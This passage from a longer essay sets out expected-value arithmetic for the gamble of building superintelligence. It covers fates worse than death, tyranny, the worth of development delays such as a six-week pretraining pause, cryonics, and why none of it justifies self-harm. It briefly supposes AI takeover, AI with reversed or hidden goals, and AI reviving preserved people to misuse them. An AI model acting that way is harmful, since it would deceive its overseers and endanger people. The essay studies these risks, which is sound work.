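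Much of the suffering in the first three rows is not worse than death, even while it lasts. But suppose someone has a 50% chance of spending their last 100 days at a quality weight of −10, and a 40% chance of two years of advanced dementia at −1. Ordinary life is then worth about 37 good years instead of 40. With a 25% chance of death from AI and an S of 140,000, the break-even probability of the worse fate rises from 0.714% to 0.716%. Even if suffering cancelled out all 40 years, the break-even probability would rise only to 0.743%, because 40 years is small compared with 1,400.

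Ordinary suffering matters more to someone who thinks the worse fate very unlikely. If the probability of that fate is one in 80,000, the expected loss from it is about 1.75 good years, less than the three years lost to ordinary suffering in this example. If the probability is one in 800, the expected loss is 175 years.

It could also matter a great deal to someone who thinks no happiness outweighs extreme suffering. About one in 600 of the Swedish patients had pain and got no relief, which is a higher rate than the one-in-800 estimate for AI. Their pain wasn't necessarily severe, but most people die with less medical help than Swedes do. If the length of the suffering counts, though, the AI risk is worse, because 1,400 years is about 73,000 times as long as a week.

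People can reduce ordinary suffering without superintelligence. Slotman and colleagues found that, among cancer patients with pain, 81% of those who died in a palliative care setting or had specialist palliative care at home got complete relief, compared with 72% of those without specialist help. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups of patients, but it suggests that better care could make the gamble less appealing.

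### Tyranny without superintelligence

A long-lasting tyranny could also arise in a world without superintelligence. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions stable totalitarianism as a long-term danger that some people think deserves priority. Current AI can already help a government read private messages and identify its critics. Enforcing a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would also require monitoring powerful computers everywhere, and a carelessly designed ban could give its enforcers too much power.

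An ordinary lifespan limits the harm to any one person. Forty years at −10 add up to −400, so a 1% chance of that life instead of forty good years lowers the value of ordinary mortality by 4.4 good years. The regime could outlast its victims by centuries, which matters to anyone who cares about their descendants but not to a thoroughly selfish person.

### How much one action changes

No individual can choose for the whole world, but people can change the probabilities slightly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in that view, but he is right that neither the chance of death nor the chance of a worse fate is fixed.

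Suppose an action lowers a person's chance of death by a and their chance of a worse fate by b, at a cost of c good years. It is in their own interest if

1400 × a + (1400 + S) × b > c.

At an S of 140,000, an hour's effort is worthwhile if it lowers the person's chance of the worse fate by about one in 1.2 billion, or their chance of death by about one in 12 million. Few people who sign a petition can expect to have that much influence, though a safety researcher or a regulator might. The effort would also benefit about eight billion other people, so the case for it is far stronger for someone who cares about them.

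People inside the companies have more influence than most. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Those methods could be useful even to people who disagree about when to use them.

### The price of a six-week delay

In Bostrom's model, someone with 40 expected years left has a yearly death risk of 1/40. Their chance of dying during a six-week delay is therefore 6/52 × 1/40, or about 0.29%.

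If AI has a 20% chance of killing a person, the gamble is worth about 1,120 good years to them, ignoring fates worse than death. With a delay, they have a 0.29% chance of missing the gamble, which loses them 3.2 years on average, but they gain a tenth of a year before the launch, so the net loss is 3.1 years. At an S of 140,000, the delay makes up for this if it lowers the chance of the worse fate by 3.1/141,400, or about 2 in 100,000. Lowering the chance of death from 20% to 19.78% would also be enough.

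If the chance of the worse fate starts at one in 800, the needed reduction of 2 in 100,000 is less than a fiftieth of it. If it starts at one in 80,000, even eliminating it would not justify the delay. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it made death sufficiently less likely, which it might. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, six weeks of research would lower the chance of death by about 0.24 percentage points, just over the 0.22 needed.

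Whether a six-week delay is worthwhile depends heavily on age. Someone with five years left has a 2.3% chance of dying in those six weeks, so the delay would have to reduce the chance of the worse fate by about 18 in 100,000 to be worthwhile. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has only about a 0.008% chance of dying in that time. The delay leaves them no worse off on balance, because six more weeks before facing the AI risk slightly outweigh the small chance of dying before the launch.

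Real delays may be much shorter than they look. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up). No security incident prompted the decision. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

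The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two or three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so most of the time is not lost.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such rules would delay superintelligence. The table shows how much a person with 40 expected years left would lose from each delay, with the same 20% death risk and an S of 140,000.

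| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance of dying first | Fall in the chance of the worse fate that repays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.017% | 0.13 in 100,000 |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 0.25% | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| Six-week delay to superintelligence itself | 42 days | 0.29% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 0.86% | 6.6 in 100,000 |
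| One-year delay to superintelligence itself | 365 days | 2.5% | 19 in 100,000 |

A delay of two or three days gives outside researchers little extra time, but it also does little harm. The harm depends on how much later superintelligence arrives, while much of the benefit depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. The delay could be very worthwhile if the company fixes serious weaknesses in its security or alignment, but the benefit could be close to nothing if it would have spent those weeks on other work anyway. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym, raised that possibility, and nobody outside the company can easily rule it out.

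### Delay or work on the worst outcomes

Supporting a delay makes sense for someone who expects safety to improve during it, but a delay can backfire. Suppose a careful company slows down, making a less careful rival one percentage point more likely to reach superintelligence first. If the rival's chance of causing the worse fate is 0.2 percentage points higher than the careful company's, the slowdown adds 2 in 100,000 to the risk of that fate, which cancels the gain that would have justified a six-week delay. Bostrom also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good.

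An international agreement would reduce this problem. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. A self-interested person can support a modest delay that applies to every leading company without deciding which of them is right.

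Work on preventing the worst outcomes avoids the main drawback of delay, since it doesn't make anyone wait longer for life-extending medicine. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that extra work in this area could be especially valuable because so few people do it, and that preventing the worst cases may be easier than solving alignment completely. It recommends research on reducing the risk of near misses and destructive conflict between AIs, along with better coordination and security at AI companies. It also favours narrow measures over broad social changes, which affect so many other things that they could backfire. The Center focuses on s-risk, so some of its proposals would do little for anyone alive today. A selfish person would benefit more from checks against reversed goals and limits on what rulers can do with obedient AI.

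General alignment research still compares well with targeted work. Cutting a 20% chance of death by a hundredth is worth 2.8 good years. If S is 140,000, cutting a one-in-800 chance of the worse fate by a hundredth is worth 1.8 years, so targeted work is the better choice if it reduces its risk more than 1.6 times as fast as general research reduces the risk of death. That is believable in a neglected field. If the chance of the worse fate is one in 80,000, targeted work would have to be about 160 times as fast, which is much harder to believe. Some projects, such as finding out whether a model is hiding its goals, could help with both risks.

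### Cryonic preservation

Cryonics offers one person much the same gamble. Soon after someone dies, a cryonics organisation cools their body or brain to a very low temperature, in the hope that future technology can revive them, perhaps as an upload. Nobody has revived a preserved person, and it may never be possible. If it becomes possible, the person might wake to centuries of good life, or under the control of someone who means them harm.

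By then the person has already died, so they are not risking any ordinary years. Let q be the share of possible revivals that would be worse than death. Apart from the fee, preservation is a good bet if

(1 − q) × 1400 > q × S,

which means that q has to be below 1400/(1400 + S). The limit is 9.1% if S is 14,000, 0.99% if it is 140,000 and 0.1% if it is 1.4 million. The chance that revival works at all does not appear in the formula. A low chance makes preservation poor value for money, but it makes good and bad awakenings rarer in the same proportion.

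Reviving someone would take deliberate effort, and the people most likely to make that effort want the person to live well. An indifferent AI would have little reason to revive anyone. But an AI with a distorted idea of human welfare might revive everyone it could, and one that wanted human minds for research might find preserved brains convenient. Someone who thinks q is above the limit should refuse preservation, and someone who thinks it is well below should decide mainly on the fee and the chance of success.

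Unlike the development of AI, preservation is a choice people can make alone and change while they are alive. Refusing it protects them only from what might happen after their death, not from a takeover during their lifetime. Preservation is no reason to die sooner, since the methods may improve and people will learn more about what the future will be like.

### Why none of this is a reason for self-harm

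Fear of a future worse than death can lead someone to think they should die before it arrives, but the argument gives nobody a reason to harm themselves.

The probabilities are far too uncertain to justify anything irreversible. Changing one invented number can turn a frightening result into a reassuring one, and people who are frightened or depressed tend to expect the worst. Death would be permanent even if the estimate that prompted it was wrong.

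Dying would also mean losing every good future. That includes the much longer life that AI might bring, and also ordinary years with friends, family and things worth doing, which people can have whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. With a 25% chance of death from AI and a one-in-800 chance of a worse fate, a good outcome is still about 600 times as likely as the worse one. The figures on ordinary dying are no reason for despair either, since nearly all the Swedish patients with pain got at least some relief.

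There is time to learn more. No AI takeover has happened, researchers are still finding out how AI systems behave, and governments and companies can still make them safer. Today's estimates will probably look crude in a few years. Intense fear can also ease with time, treatment and the company of other people, even while the questions about AI remain unanswered.

Anyone who feels distressed by these ideas or is thinking about suicide should talk to someone they trust or contact a crisis line now.
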